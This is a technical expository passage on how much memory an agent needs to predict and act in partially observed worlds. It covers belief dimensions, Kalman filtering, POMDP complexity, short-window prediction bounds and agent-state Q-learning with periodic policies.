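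The statistical complexity is typically infinite in such cases, so Jurgens and Crutchfield measure how fast it grows with precision. They divide the space of beliefs into cells of width ε and calculate the entropy of the cell that the agent's belief falls in. For small ε,

memory needed ≈ d · log2(1/ε).

When the beliefs correspond to predictive states, d is the statistical complexity dimension. Each halving of ε requires d more bits of memory. For a chain with N hidden states, d is at most N − 1, because a belief consists of N probabilities that add up to one. d is zero for any process with finitely many predictive states, and also for the simple nonunifilar source, whose required memory levels off at 2.71 bits.

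The coin-tossing machine shows where d comes from, although its d describes redundant beliefs. Each toss provides one bit of information and shrinks the differences between earlier beliefs by a factor of three. The agent therefore has to remember one more toss to make its belief three times as precise, which gives d = 1/log2 3, or about 0.63. More generally, for two hidden states, d is the number of bits of new information per observation divided by the average rate at which these differences shrink, also in bits. This formula holds if different observations always lead to separate regions of beliefs, but gives only an upper limit if those regions overlap.

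Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, try to correct for this overlap by subtracting the rate at which a predictor can discard information about the past. For the simple nonunifilar source, this rate equals the rate at which new information arrives, so the correction gives the right dimension, zero.

*On three papers by Jurgens & Crutchfield* (Grassberger, 2024) disputes much of this work. Grassberger argues that the set of beliefs is always countable, because a real observer starts at some finite time and there are only countably many finite histories. Only the closure of the set, which includes beliefs that would take an infinitely long history to reach, can be uncountable. He is right about the counting, and Jurgens and Crutchfield's own formal definition of the set uses only finite sequences. But whether the set is countable makes little difference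 to an agent with limited memory, because even a countable infinity of beliefs won't fit in a finite memory, and the agent may still need a different belief for every history it could have seen.

Grassberger also argues that many published dimensions and discard rates are wrong because the calculations confuse overlaps between sets of beliefs with overlaps between their closures. In one example with two hidden states and three symbols, Jurgens and Crutchfield calculated that a predictor could discard 0.4499 bits per step. Grassberger checked histories of fewer than 12 symbols, found no two with the same forecasts, and concluded that the correct figure is zero. His check applies directly to perfect prediction, where even a tiny difference between forecasts matters. It is less relevant to memory at limited precision, because two histories can give forecasts that differ by too little for the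 agent to distinguish.

Even a correct dimension does not measure how much the extra precision improves prediction. In the three-room example, Jurgens and Crutchfield find dimensions close to 2, the maximum, when α is near 1/3 and the sensor is almost useless. Suppose x is 0.1 and the sensor is right 34 per cent of the time. Exact prediction then takes unlimited memory, but an agent that always gave the three reports equal probabilities would lose less than a ten-millionth of a bit per step relative to exact prediction.

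Grassberger proposes measuring how much memory an agent needs to bring its extra log loss below a given level, which avoids this problem. He expects the memory to grow as some power of 1/loss, but it may grow much more slowly. If the forecasts stay away from 0 and 1, a forecast error of size ε adds log loss proportional to ε². An agent that can keep its belief accurate to within ε therefore cuts its extra loss to about a quarter with each additional d bits of memory. Approximations that need little memory, including finite windows, can work well even when exact prediction is impossible.

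### Worlds with manageable beliefs

Exact prediction takes finite memory if the process has finitely many predictive states. This is true of every process with a finite unifilar model, such as the even process, and every process with finite Markov order and a finite set of symbols. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* notes that infinitely many predictive states therefore imply infinite Markov order. The reverse is not true, since the even process has infinite Markov order but finitely many predictive states.

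In some worlds, a finite string of symbols returns the agent's belief to its starting point, whatever the agent believed before. Grassberger found that 108 models in a family of 256 simple ones have such a string. In the model known as rule 22, one of the shortest has 11 symbols. An agent that sees the string can forget everything before it, but may still need infinitely many beliefs because the wait for the next reset has no upper limit.

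When a hidden variable can take a continuous range of values, a belief about it is a probability curve, and in general no finite list of numbers describes that curve exactly. The best-known exception is the Kalman filter, which applies when the hidden variables evolve linearly, the observations depend on them linearly, and all the noise is normally distributed. The belief is then always a normal distribution, so for one hidden variable the agent only needs to store the mean and variance.

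For example, let the hidden variable be multiplied by 0.9 at each step and then receive a random shock with variance 1. The agent observes it with an independent error that also has variance 1. If the agent's current belief has mean m and variance v, it predicts a mean of 0.9m and a variance of u = 0.81v + 1. It then sees the observation z and updates its belief to

new m = 0.9m + K(z − 0.9m)

new v = (1 − K)u,

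where K = u/(u + 1). The weight K is larger when the agent is less sure of its own prediction. None of the observations affects v or K, which settle at fixed values after a few steps, with K at about 0.60. From then on, the agent needs to store only m.

But m is continuous, so storing it exactly would take infinitely many bits. Because it has dimension 1, each halving of the rounding error takes one more bit. A finite set of predictive states limits the number of bits, but the Kalman filter limits only how many numbers the agent stores.

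A belief over finitely many hidden states is also a finite list of numbers, but the list can be very long. A world described by 20 on–off variables has 2^20 states, so a general belief about it contains more than a million probabilities. Each extra variable doubles the number. For an agent much smaller than its world, the length of this list may be a more serious problem than the precision of any one probability.

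### The cost of acting on beliefs

An agent that can store and update its belief may still find it hard to decide what to do. Researchers study this problem using partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which an agent acts on a Markovian world but observes it only incompletely. The belief contains everything in the history that the agent needs to choose well, so in principle the agent can treat it as the state of an ordinary decision problem with no hidden variables.

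Planning is hard because the best action now may depend on what the agent would learn from it and how it would then respond. A complete plan specifies an action for every sequence of observations that might occur. With two actions, two possible observations and ten decisions, each plan covers 1,023 situations, and there are 2^1023 plans. Belief-based methods avoid checking the plans one by one, but there are limits to how much any method can help.

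Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved one such limit in 1987. They studied the problem of deciding whether any policy for a POMDP, including one that uses the whole history, achieves a given expected total reward within a given horizon. The input lists all the POMDP's states, actions, observations and probabilities, and the horizon is no longer than the number of states. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve using working memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE, which most computer scientists think is false. If the agent can see the state, the corresponding problem is solvable in polynomial time.

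This theorem is about planning. When the states are listed explicitly, updating a belief over N states takes at most about N² multiplications, so the agent can forecast the next observation quickly even in a POMDP where finding the best policy is intractable. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and many POMDPs are much easier.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved a stronger result in 1999 for problems with no fixed horizon. No algorithm can always decide whether some plan reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. This holds even if the agent receives no observations while carrying out its plan, which is then just a sequence of actions. Approximation doesn't remove the difficulty, because no algorithm can reliably distinguish problems in which some plan almost always succeeds from those in which every plan almost always fails.

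They proved similar results for infinite-horizon POMDPs in which the agent maximizes total, average, or discounted reward. With discounting, however, the undecidable question is whether the best achievable value exceeds an exact threshold. An agent can approximate that value to any precision by planning far enough ahead, because discounting makes distant rewards negligible. But if the value equals the threshold, no approximation is precise enough to show whether it exceeds it. An agent that only needs a nearly optimal policy doesn't need the answer, but it still has to solve a long finite-horizon problem.

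## How well can an agent predict from a short stretch of the past?

Exact prediction can take unlimited memory, but an agent that tolerates a small average error can often make do with a short window of recent observations. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved a simple limit on that error. Let I be the number of bits of information that the past observations share with all the future ones. The best predictor that uses only the last ℓ observations then satisfies

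average KL error ≤ I/ℓ.

A predictor's KL error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its forecast from the forecast of a predictor that knows the true law and remembers the whole history. The best window predictor forecasts the correct probabilities given what it remembers, so its KL error equals its memory loss.

### Why the errors cannot continue

The proof uses the information that an agent gains after a bad forecast. If the whole history would have allowed a much better forecast than the window did, the next observation provides information about the forgotten past, and that observation stays in the agent's window for the next ℓ steps. The forgotten past contains at most I bits of information about the future, so the agent cannot keep making bad forecasts for long.

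We can turn this into a proof by dividing time into blocks of ℓ steps and imagining a forgetful agent that erases its memory at the start of each block but remembers everything within the block. By the chain rule, its memory losses over one block add up to the information that the block's observations share with the past before the block, which is at most I. An agent with a window of length ℓ always remembers at least as far back as the start of the current block, so it never does worse than the forgetful agent. It therefore loses at most I bits over ℓ steps, or I/ℓ bits per step.

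If the statistics of the process do not change over time, the losses of windows of length 0, 1, 2 and so on add up to exactly I. For the even process, the first three losses are 0.2516, 0.2075 and 0.1258 bits, and the full series sums to 0.918 bits. A window of ten symbols should therefore lose at most 0.092 bits per step. It loses only about 0.008 because the losses in this process shrink much faster than 1/ℓ.

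### A world with 1,024 hidden states

The past of a hidden Markov process affects its future only through the present hidden state, so with n hidden states, I is at most log2 n. With 1,024 hidden states, I is at most 10 bits, and an agent that remembers the last 100 observations has an average error of at most 0.1 bits. A forecaster loses about that much by giving a 50 per cent probability to an event whose true probability is 68 per cent. Guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.01 bits would take 1,000 observations.

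This calculation doesn't depend on how long the influence of the past lasts. Sharan and colleagues illustrate this with a world that repeats a fixed sequence of bits forever, so its starting point affects every later bit. Suppose the sequence has 1,024 bits and contains every string of ten bits exactly once. An agent that remembers ten bits always knows its place in the sequence and predicts perfectly, but an agent that remembers only nine loses a full bit at every step, because each string of nine bits occurs twice, followed once by a 0 and once by a 1.

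### How far the theorem can be improved

Some sources require a window this long. Sharan and colleagues describe a source that emits random bits, repeats the first few and starts again. Suppose it emits 90 random bits and repeats the first ten, and the agent knows its position in this 100-step cycle. Any window shorter than 90 misses the bit that the source is about to repeat, so the agent loses one bit on each of the ten repetitions, or 0.1 bits per step on average. The past and future of this source share 9 bits on average, so the theorem guarantees an error of 0.1 bits at a window length of exactly 90. More generally, Sharan and colleagues prove that some worlds with n hidden states require a window proportional to (log n)/ε for an average error of ε.

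A long window also takes a lot of data to use well. An agent can calculate the right forecast for any window if it knows the law of its world. Otherwise, it can count what has followed each window before, but 100 binary observations can form 2^100 (about 10^30) different strings. Its frequencies will be inaccurate until it has seen the common strings many times. Lengthening the window reduces the memory loss but increases the model loss until the agent has enough data.

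An agent that learns the hidden states could in principle predict well from less data than counting windows requires, but computation is an obstacle. A model with 1,024 hidden states and two symbols has only about a million transition probabilities, and the data needed to predict well is roughly proportional to that number. For a large alphabet of d symbols, however, Sharan and colleagues construct worlds in which every algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d needs at least d^(c(log n)/ε) observations, for some constant c. Counting windows needs no more than this, apart from the value of c.

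The lower bound on data depends on an unproved assumption about constraint satisfaction problems, where the task is to find values for many yes–no variables that satisfy a list of conditions. The assumption is that no fast algorithm can tell a random list from one that a hidden assignment of values almost satisfies, unless the list is very long. In the constructed worlds, random symbols select some of the variables, and the next few symbols depend on the hidden values of those variables, so predicting those later symbols would reveal whether a hidden assignment exists. Other researchers have proved the assumption only for some broad classes of algorithms.

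For binary observations, Sharan and colleagues assume instead that it is hard to learn which of many bits determine a noisy parity. They note that these constructions are very sensitive to noise, since changing one bit changes the parity. They conjecture that worlds where a few corrupted observations don't ruin a forecast may take far less data to learn.

### Why exact prediction may still need much more memory

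I measures how much the past reveals about the future, but storing I bits is not always enough for an agent to predict perfectly. Sharan and colleagues cite a result of Harsha and colleagues showing that, for some processes, the shortest record that preserves everything relevant to the future has an average length exponential in I.

The simple nonunifilar source is a milder case, with 0.15 bits shared between past and future and a statistical complexity of 2.71 bits. The theorem still guarantees that a predictor using the last 15 symbols loses at most 0.01 bits per step on average. Average error gives little weight to small or rare differences between histories, which an exact predictor must preserve.

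### A clue seen once and needed much later

Average error can also understate differences that matter. Suppose a sign at the start of a path shows which of two bridges is safe, and an agent reaches the bridges 10,000 steps later without seeing that information again. If the agent remembers only its last 100 observations, it will have forgotten the sign. Its forecast of which bridge will hold incurs a loss of one bit, which adds only 0.0001 bits per step to its average loss over the journey. But it chooses the wrong bridge half the time, which one bit of memory would have prevented.

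Sharan and colleagues therefore suggest that their theorem partly exposes a weakness of average error as a measure of prediction. A language model can score well by guessing common words correctly from the last few words while losing track of the story. They propose scoring predictors only at selected steps, as a question-answering test does, or giving more credit for predicting less common observations. They regard the theorem as good news for tasks such as financial forecasting, where they consider average error meaningful.

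### Windows and recursive memory

A window keeps only the most recent observations, while a recursively updated agent state can keep whatever is useful, such as the direction on the sign or the first ten bits of the 100-step cycle. In the even process, a window of ten symbols can hold any of 232 different strings, but the parity bit has only two values.

The difference can be much larger. If state A of the even process emits 1 and moves to B with probability 0.99 instead of 0.5, long runs of 1s become common. A window then has to grow by about 138 symbols to halve its memory loss, while the parity bit is still enough.

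Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, compare windows with rounded beliefs for processes with finitely many hidden states. They measure the information about the whole future that each memory loses, which can be written δ. For small δ,

number of windows ≈ (1/δ)^(h/λ)

number of rounded beliefs ≲ (1/δ)^D₀.

Here h is the rate at which the number of possible windows grows with their length, λ is the rate at which δ shrinks with that length, and D₀ is the fractal dimension of the set of beliefs. In the original even process, halving δ takes two more symbols, which multiplies the number of possible windows by about 2.6. λ can be arbitrarily small even when a process has finitely many predictive states. The number of windows can therefore grow arbitrarily fast as δ shrinks, even though a fixed number of beliefs would be enough.

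The formula for rounded beliefs gives only an upper limit, and windows can be better when h/λ is below D₀. The formula also counts the beliefs without describing how an agent would update them. A rounded belief and the next observation do not generally determine the next exact belief, so an agent that stores only the rounded belief may introduce a new error at every step.

Windows do catch up with any finite recursive memory eventually. Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, proved this without assuming that the observations follow any probabilities. They consider a fixed binary sequence and define its finite-state predictability as the lowest long-run fraction of wrong guesses that any machine with finitely many states can achieve. On any sequence, the best predictor with a window of length ℓ exceeds the error rate of the best machine with S states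 by at most

√(ln S / (2(ℓ + 1))).

The reasoning resembles that behind the short-memory theorem, since a machine with S states can carry at most log2 S bits from the past. For 1,024 states, the difference is at most 18.5 percentage points with a window of 100 symbols and 1.9 points with a window of 10,000. Feder and colleagues also show that a predictor that uses Lempel–Ziv data compression to gradually lengthen its window reaches the finite-state predictability in the long run, without knowing the sequence in advance.

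Counting wrong guesses can completely hide the value of memory. In the even process, an agent that always guesses 1 is wrong a third of the time. Knowing the parity bit improves the agent's probabilities but can't lower its error rate, because a 1 is always at least as likely as a 0.

### When a window is enough to act on

An agent that acts may need more than good average forecasts of its observations. Its policy affects which histories occur, so a window may be adequate under one policy but not another. Its rewards may also depend on hidden states that the next few observations do not reveal. Researchers therefore ask whether an agent can closely approximate the correct belief state from a window.

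How well an agent can predict from a short stretch of the past depends on whether its filter, the rule for updating its beliefs, is stable. A filter is stable if, when two agents start with different beliefs but take the same actions and see the same observations, their beliefs converge. With a stable filter, an agent that remembers only a recent window of actions and observations can assume some fixed belief at the start of the window and update it from there. The result will be close to the belief that the whole history would have given. Stability also helps an agent that stores rounded beliefs, because its rounding errors fade.

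Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, use a condition based on overlaps. To find the overlap of two distributions, take the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome and add them up. Identical distributions have an overlap of 1, and distributions with no outcome in common have an overlap of 0. Let δ(T) be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and δ(Q) the smallest overlap between their observation distributions. Now define

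α = (1 − δ(T))(2 − δ(Q)).

If α is less than 1, the expected distance between the two beliefs after n steps is at most 2αⁿ, where 2 is the maximum possible distance. This bound requires only that the assumed starting belief not rule out anything that is actually possible.

For example, suppose an object switches between two rooms with probability 0.3 at each step, and a sensor reports the right room three-quarters of the time. Then δ(T) is 0.6, δ(Q) is 0.5 and α is 0.6. After ten steps, the two agents' probabilities for either room differ by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

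Kara and Yüksel turn this into a planning method. They calculate the belief that each possible window would produce from a fixed starting belief, then solve an ordinary decision problem with these beliefs as its states. Under further conditions on smoothness and discounting, the resulting policy is nearly optimal, and the bound on its shortfall shrinks exponentially as the window grows. But the number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length, reaching about two million at ten steps with just two actions and two observations.

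The condition on α is sufficient but not necessary, and it can fail in worlds where the agent hardly needs memory. If the sensor in the two rooms were perfect, δ(Q) would be 0 and α would rise to 0.8, even though the agent could then ignore the past. If two states can never lead to the same next state under some action, δ(T) is 0 and α is at least 1, however good the sensor is.

In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) replace this condition with one on the sensor alone. A world is γ-observable if, for any two beliefs about its state, the distance between the observation distributions they predict is at least γ times the distance between the beliefs. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has a γ of 1/2.

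γ can be 0 even when every pair of states produces different observations. Suppose the world contains two hidden bits, and the sensor picks one at random and shows which bit it picked and its value. Any two states then produce different observations, but an agent that knows only that the bits are equal expects the same observations as one that knows only that they differ. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can remain hard when only pairs of states are distinguishable. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time.

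When γ is above 0, the expected difference between beliefs shrinks exponentially with the window length ℓ, whatever the actions do to the world. The speed matters because errors accumulate over a long plan. If belief errors fell only as 1/ℓ or more slowly, the window would have to be longer than the plan to keep the total error small. With exponential decay and a fixed γ, the window needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of states and steps. Golowich and colleagues use this to find nearly optimal policies in quasipolynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential time.

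Their result describes how the window grows but gives little guidance on how long an actual window should be. In the proof of exponential decay, each step multiplies one measure of the difference by 1 − γ⁴/2^40, which is just under 1. For a γ of 1/2, the proof would require a window of more than ten trillion steps, though a much shorter one may well work in practice.

The two-bridge world fails both conditions. A state in which the left bridge is safe never leads to one in which the right bridge is safe, so δ(T) is 0. The view along the path is the same whichever bridge is safe, so γ is also 0. Two agents that start along the path with different beliefs about the bridges will still disagree when they arrive.

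A window with a small recursive memory can succeed even here. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, call a world ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the hidden state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ in every state. If ρ is 1/2, the chance that ten guesses in a row are all wrong is at most 1 in 1,024. The agent doesn't know which recent guesses were right, so it stores its recent actions, observations and guesses, along with the probability that each guess was the latest correct one. These probabilities can depend on the whole history, so the method works without filter stability.

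If the agent can see its position on the path, a coin toss about which bridge is safe gives a ρ of 1/2. An agent that has read the sign gives weight only to guesses that agree with the sign, so the weights preserve the clue long after the sign has left the window. Dobson and colleagues also construct worlds with informative sensors in which the number of steps for differences between beliefs to fade is proportional to the number of hidden states. That is too slow for Golowich and colleagues' short-window argument, but the worlds are decodable, so the combined memory still allows quasipolynomial-time planning.

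## What goes wrong when an agent treats its own memory as the state of the world?

An agent that does not know the law of its world cannot calculate a belief state, so it has no direct way to check whether its memory is good enough. Many learning algorithms assume that it is, treating the agent state as the full state and learning which action works best in each agent state. If the agent state is not Markovian, the agent may learn a poor policy and misjudge how well that policy will do.

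### One agent state, several situations

Dong and colleagues study this problem in a setting where the probabilities of the next observation may depend on the entire history, and the world need not have a finite set of hidden states. The agent has finitely many agent states and moves between them by a fixed rule. Since the number of possible histories grows with every step, many of them must lead to the same agent state, even though they may give different probabilities for future observations.

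*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) gives an example with positions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The agent starts at position 1 and has two actions, 0 and 1. Action 0 is correct at positions 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, where the gaps grow by one each time, and action 1 is correct everywhere else. A correct action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the next position. An incorrect action gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to position 1. The agent sees only whether its position is odd or even.

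An agent that remembered its whole history would always know its position and never make a mistake. With a discount factor of 0.9, where a reward k steps away counts for 0.9^k of its value, its total discounted reward would be 10. Suppose instead the agent state is just the latest reading. "Odd" may then mean position 1, where action 0 is right, or position 3, where action 0 is wrong.

### What Q-learning converges to

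Q-learning, one of the most widely used learning algorithms, keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a). Each is an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. When the agent takes a in s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it moves Q(s, a) a small way towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the next action a′. In a fully observed Markov decision process (MDP), where the agent sees the full state, the table converges to the correct values under standard conditions, and choosing the action with the highest value is optimal.

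With a non-Markovian agent state, the table can still converge, but to the solution of a different problem. Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Adaptive Agent Design*, prove this for soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. They define this problem using a surrogate chain, a Markovian model whose states are the agent states. Its reward for taking action *a* in agent state *s* is the average reward that followed *a* in *s* while the agent was gathering data, and its transition probabilities are averaged in the same way.

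The theorem has three main conditions. The agent must gather its data with a fixed policy under which the whole process settles into stable long-run averages. It must try every action in every agent state under that policy, and the learning steps must shrink at a suitable rate. For a particular history, the expected update may differ from the one the surrogate chain would give. These differences average to zero over all the histories that lead to the same agent state, because the surrogate's probabilities are averages over those histories.

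Earlier papers proved related results for other learning methods. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) covers a broader class of methods that adjust the policy to encourage exploration. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) replaces the table with a weighted sum of features. It proves convergence when the agent evaluates a fixed policy, but its results for Q-learning with a finite memory apply to features that divide the possible values into cells.

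We can calculate the surrogate chain exactly for the row of positions. Suppose the agent gathers data by choosing each action with a fair coin toss. It is then right half the time at every position, so it spends 1/2 of its time at position 1, 1/4 at position 2, 1/8 at position 3 and so on. Action 0 is right after 76 per cent of odd readings and 94 per cent of even ones. The best policy in the surrogate chain is therefore to always choose action 0, with an estimated return of 6.67.

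The actual return is 4.02. An agent that always chooses action 0 goes from position 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, earning 1, 1 and −1. Position 3 produced only 19 per cent of the odd readings in the coin-tossing data, but it produces half of them once the agent acts on what it learned from that data. After an odd reading, the agent still forecasts an even one with probability 0.76, which was correct under coin tossing, but the right probability is now 0.5. The resulting model loss is 0.23 bits.

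The estimate depends on how the agent chose its actions while gathering data. If it had chosen action 0 almost every time, the surrogate chain's estimate of the return would have been about 3.10, which is too low. This dependence can't arise in a fully observed MDP, because the result of an action in a given state does not depend on how the agent got there.

### Why convergence does not mean good behavior

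Velicheti and colleagues divide the shortfall from optimal behavior into two parts. The first comes from the temperature, a setting τ in soft Q-learning that determines how often the agent chooses actions with lower estimated values. In the surrogate chain, it costs at most

τ ln(number of actions) / (1 − γ).

With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.1, this is about 0.69. The designer can make it as small as they want by lowering the temperature, although the method for improving the memory requires some smoothness.

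They call the second part representational and consider it essential. The agent state limits how well the policy can do, and the surrogate chain averages over data from a particular policy. No general bound exists without further assumptions about the world. If the world is a POMDP and the agent state is a stable filter, so that old errors fade, the policy is nearly optimal apart from the effect of temperature.

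The representational part combines two problems that need different remedies. In the row of positions, Q-learning finds the best fixed rule that uses only the latest reading, so the entire difference between 4.02 and 10 comes from the poor memory. In another example by Sinha and colleagues, the data also affect the result. That example has six hidden states, two possible readings and two actions, and the agent again remembers only the latest reading. The best fixed rule earns 2.633. Q-learning found that rule when the data came from a policy that chose action 0 with probability 0.8 after one reading and 0.2 after the other. When the policy chose both actions with equal probability, Q-learning learned a rule that earned 1.064, and when the 0.8 and 0.2 were swapped, it learned one that earned nothing.

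The service station described earlier shows how an agent can miss a better policy because of the data it collects. Dong and colleagues compare their agent with two simpler ones that start by giving every customer slow service. One estimates the arrival rate and assumes it would stay the same under fast service. The other tries fast service occasionally and checks whether profits rise. Because one long wait hurts the station's reputation for the next dozen customers, occasional fast service achieves little, and neither agent ever switches. Fast service at every step would earn $0.50 per step, the highest average any policy can earn. Dong and colleagues' own agent, which uses Q-learning with a bonus for rarely tried actions, eventually learns that its choices affect future arrivals.

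They also prove a limit on how badly this agent can do. They define the distortion of an agent state as the most that two histories leading to the same agent state can differ in the best discounted reward achievable after the same action. If average rewards under the best policy based on the agent state settle in a finite time, their agent's long-run reward per step falls short of the best possible by at most four times the distortion. In some worlds, no policy that uses only the agent state can reduce the shortfall below the distortion, so the bound could be improved by at most a factor of four.

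This guarantee doesn't depend on how complicated the world is, but it is useful only if histories that share an agent state are nearly equivalent. In the row of positions, an agent that takes a wrong action loses only the reward for one right action, because it can act perfectly from position 1 onwards. If we rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires, the distortion is 1. The theorem then guarantees a shortfall of at most 4 per step, which is uninformative because no policy can earn more than 1 per step.

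### Why clocks and coins can help

A machine has two buttons, left and right. Only one is correct at a time, starting with left. Pressing the correct button earns 1 and makes the other button correct. Pressing the wrong button loses 1 and changes nothing. An agent that sees and remembers nothing has only one agent state, so a fixed deterministic rule must always press the same button. Always pressing left earns 1 once and then loses 1 on every later press, for a discounted return of −8. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives an average return of 0, and no other fixed odds do noticeably better. Alternating between the buttons, starting with left, earns the maximum return of 10.

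In a fully observed MDP, an agent gains nothing by randomizing its actions or varying them on a schedule. Each time it takes a given action in a given state, the possible futures have the same probabilities, so the best action on one visit to that state is also the best on every other. Choosing at random yields an average of the actions' values, which can't exceed the highest value. The same reasoning applies when the agent state is an exact belief state.

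Treating memory as the state of the world fails for the button machine because the agent's single memory state covers two situations. The agent can work out which situation it is in from the time, but not from its observations. Randomness also helps, because a deterministic rule that presses the wrong button once will press it at every later step, while a random rule will eventually press the right one.

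*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives another example in which randomness helps. The world has three hidden states, and the agent receives no observations. One action gives a reward of −1, 0 or 2, depending on the hidden state, and the other always gives −0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy with fixed odds chooses the second action about 39 per cent of the time, which beats always choosing the same action. In the row of positions, however, Sinha and Mahajan found that random rules did no noticeably better than deterministic ones.

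They also prove that randomness has no advantage once the policy can change with time. If we fix the agent's choices at every step but one, its expected return is a weighted average of the expected returns from the actions it might choose at that step. Replacing the random choice with the best single action therefore cannot lower the return, and we can repeat this for every step. The argument fails for a policy that must use the same odds throughout, because changing the odds at one step changes them at every other.

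A policy that never repeats could have infinitely many settings to learn, so Sinha and colleagues use periodic policies, which repeat after L steps. For the row of positions, they searched all deterministic policies with periods up to ten. The table shows the best return for each odd period and the pattern of moves that produces it.

| Period | Right moves before each wrong one | Discounted return |
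|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.022 |
| 3 | 5 | 7.479 |
| 5 | 9 | 8.810 |
| 7 | 13 | 9.340 |
| 9 | 17 | 9.607 |

A longer period is not always better. Period 4 gives 6.184, less than period 3, and period 10 does no better than period 5. While the agent makes no mistakes, its position is odd exactly when the step number is odd, so a clock with an even period repeats information the agent already has. With an odd period L, the clock and the reading together distinguish 2L positions. No periodic policy reaches 10, because the gaps between the positions where action 0 is right keep growing, so the correct sequence of actions never repeats.

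Periodic Q-learning finds such policies by keeping L tables of estimated values, one for each reading of the clock. At each step, the agent updates the current table using the next one. Sinha and colleagues prove that the tables converge to the solution of a surrogate problem whose rewards and transition probabilities also repeat every L steps.

The policy that gathers the data must be periodic, or all the tables may converge to the same values. The result therefore depends even more on the choice of data. In the example with six hidden states, the best policy of period 2 earns 6.793, far more than the best fixed rule. Periodic Q-learning found it when the data came from a policy that alternated between the two unequal sets of odds described above. When the same alternation began one step later, it learned a policy that earned only 0.532, half as much as the policy it learned from coin-tossing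 data. Longer periods also need more data, since the agent updates each table only once every L steps.

A clock can sometimes replace a very long window. Sinha and colleagues describe a corridor where a sign at the start shows whether the agent should turn up or down at the far end, and every place in between looks the same. A window needs to be longer than the corridor to retain the sign, but an agent that remembers only its latest observation can succeed with a clock of period 3, whatever the corridor's length. It leaves at once if the sign points up and waits one step if it points down. It then moves forward on two of every three steps, so that it reaches the end when the clock reads 1 if the sign pointed up and 2 if it pointed down. The agent uses this reading to choose which way to turn.

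Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that periodicity is fundamentally different from additional memory. But they also note that one can treat the clock as part of the agent's state, and a clock of period 3 needs about 1.6 bits of storage. The agent stores the sign's message in its position relative to the clock, so it uses the world as part of its memory. One bit that recorded the sign would work as well, as with the two bridges.

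### Fixed laws that seem to change

An agent with a poor memory may think the laws of its world are changing when they are not. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.9 in one hidden condition and 0.1 in another, and the condition switches with probability 0.01 at each step. These laws never change, but an agent whose state leaves out the condition will see the action work well for about a hundred steps on average, then badly for about another hundred.

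If this agent learns one success rate from a long record, it will settle on 0.5 and lose one bit per forecast. If it instead bases each forecast on the last outcome, giving a probability of 0.81 to a repeat, it loses only 0.69 bits. Remembering more outcomes would reduce the loss further, but never below the 0.49 bits it would lose if it knew the current condition.

The overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) points out that a process can be stationary given the complete history but appear non-stationary given only an agent's compressed internal state. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) defines non-stationarity relative to an agent and its agent state. It connects this to designing worlds where no agent of limited capacity can ever stop learning, an idea related to the big world hypothesis. It also notes that a world can be non-stationary in this sense and still have an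 optimal policy that settles down, so apparent change doesn't always make continued learning worthwhile.

There is some evidence that an agent can benefit from continuing to learn from recent observations even when the underlying task is fixed. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes a 2007 analysis by Richard Sutton and colleagues in which a task's rules never changed, but an algorithm that kept tracking recent results did better in some cases than one that converged to the best fixed policy. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a theoretical example in which an agent with unlimited capacity learns a fixed hidden quantity, while one with limited capacity does best by continually learning about its latest observations.

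Continued learning helps in these cases because it provides extra memory. In the example with two hidden conditions, the agent's changing estimate of the success rate contains information about recent outcomes, and so about the current condition. Dong and colleagues include an agent's learned knowledge in its agent state because that knowledge is also something the agent retains from its history. An agent that had learned the fixed laws and kept an accurate belief about the hidden condition would gain nothing from continuing to revise its estimates of those laws.

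The agent's own learning can also make the world seem to change. In the row of positions, the return computed from the surrogate chain is 6.67 when the agent chooses actions by coin toss and 3.10 when it almost always chooses action 0. An agent's old estimates would therefore become wrong as it improved its policy, even though the world stayed the same. Sinha and colleagues' proof requires a fixed data-gathering policy, and they leave open the common case in which the agent mostly follows its current estimates and occasionally explores.

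### Learning what to remember

If the rule for updating memory is fixed, an agent can only learn how to act well given that rule. Velicheti and colleagues therefore let the agent adjust the rule as well. For each candidate rule, the agent uses soft Q-learning on stored data to find a policy, then tries that policy in the real environment. In one version, the agent tests two small, opposite changes to the rule and moves the rule towards the one that yields more reward. In another, it fits a statistical model to all its past trials and uses it to choose the next candidate.

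The main guarantees cover POMDPs with finitely many hidden states. The first version approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the rule have no first-order effect. The second eventually finds the best rule, but only among mixtures of a given list of rules.

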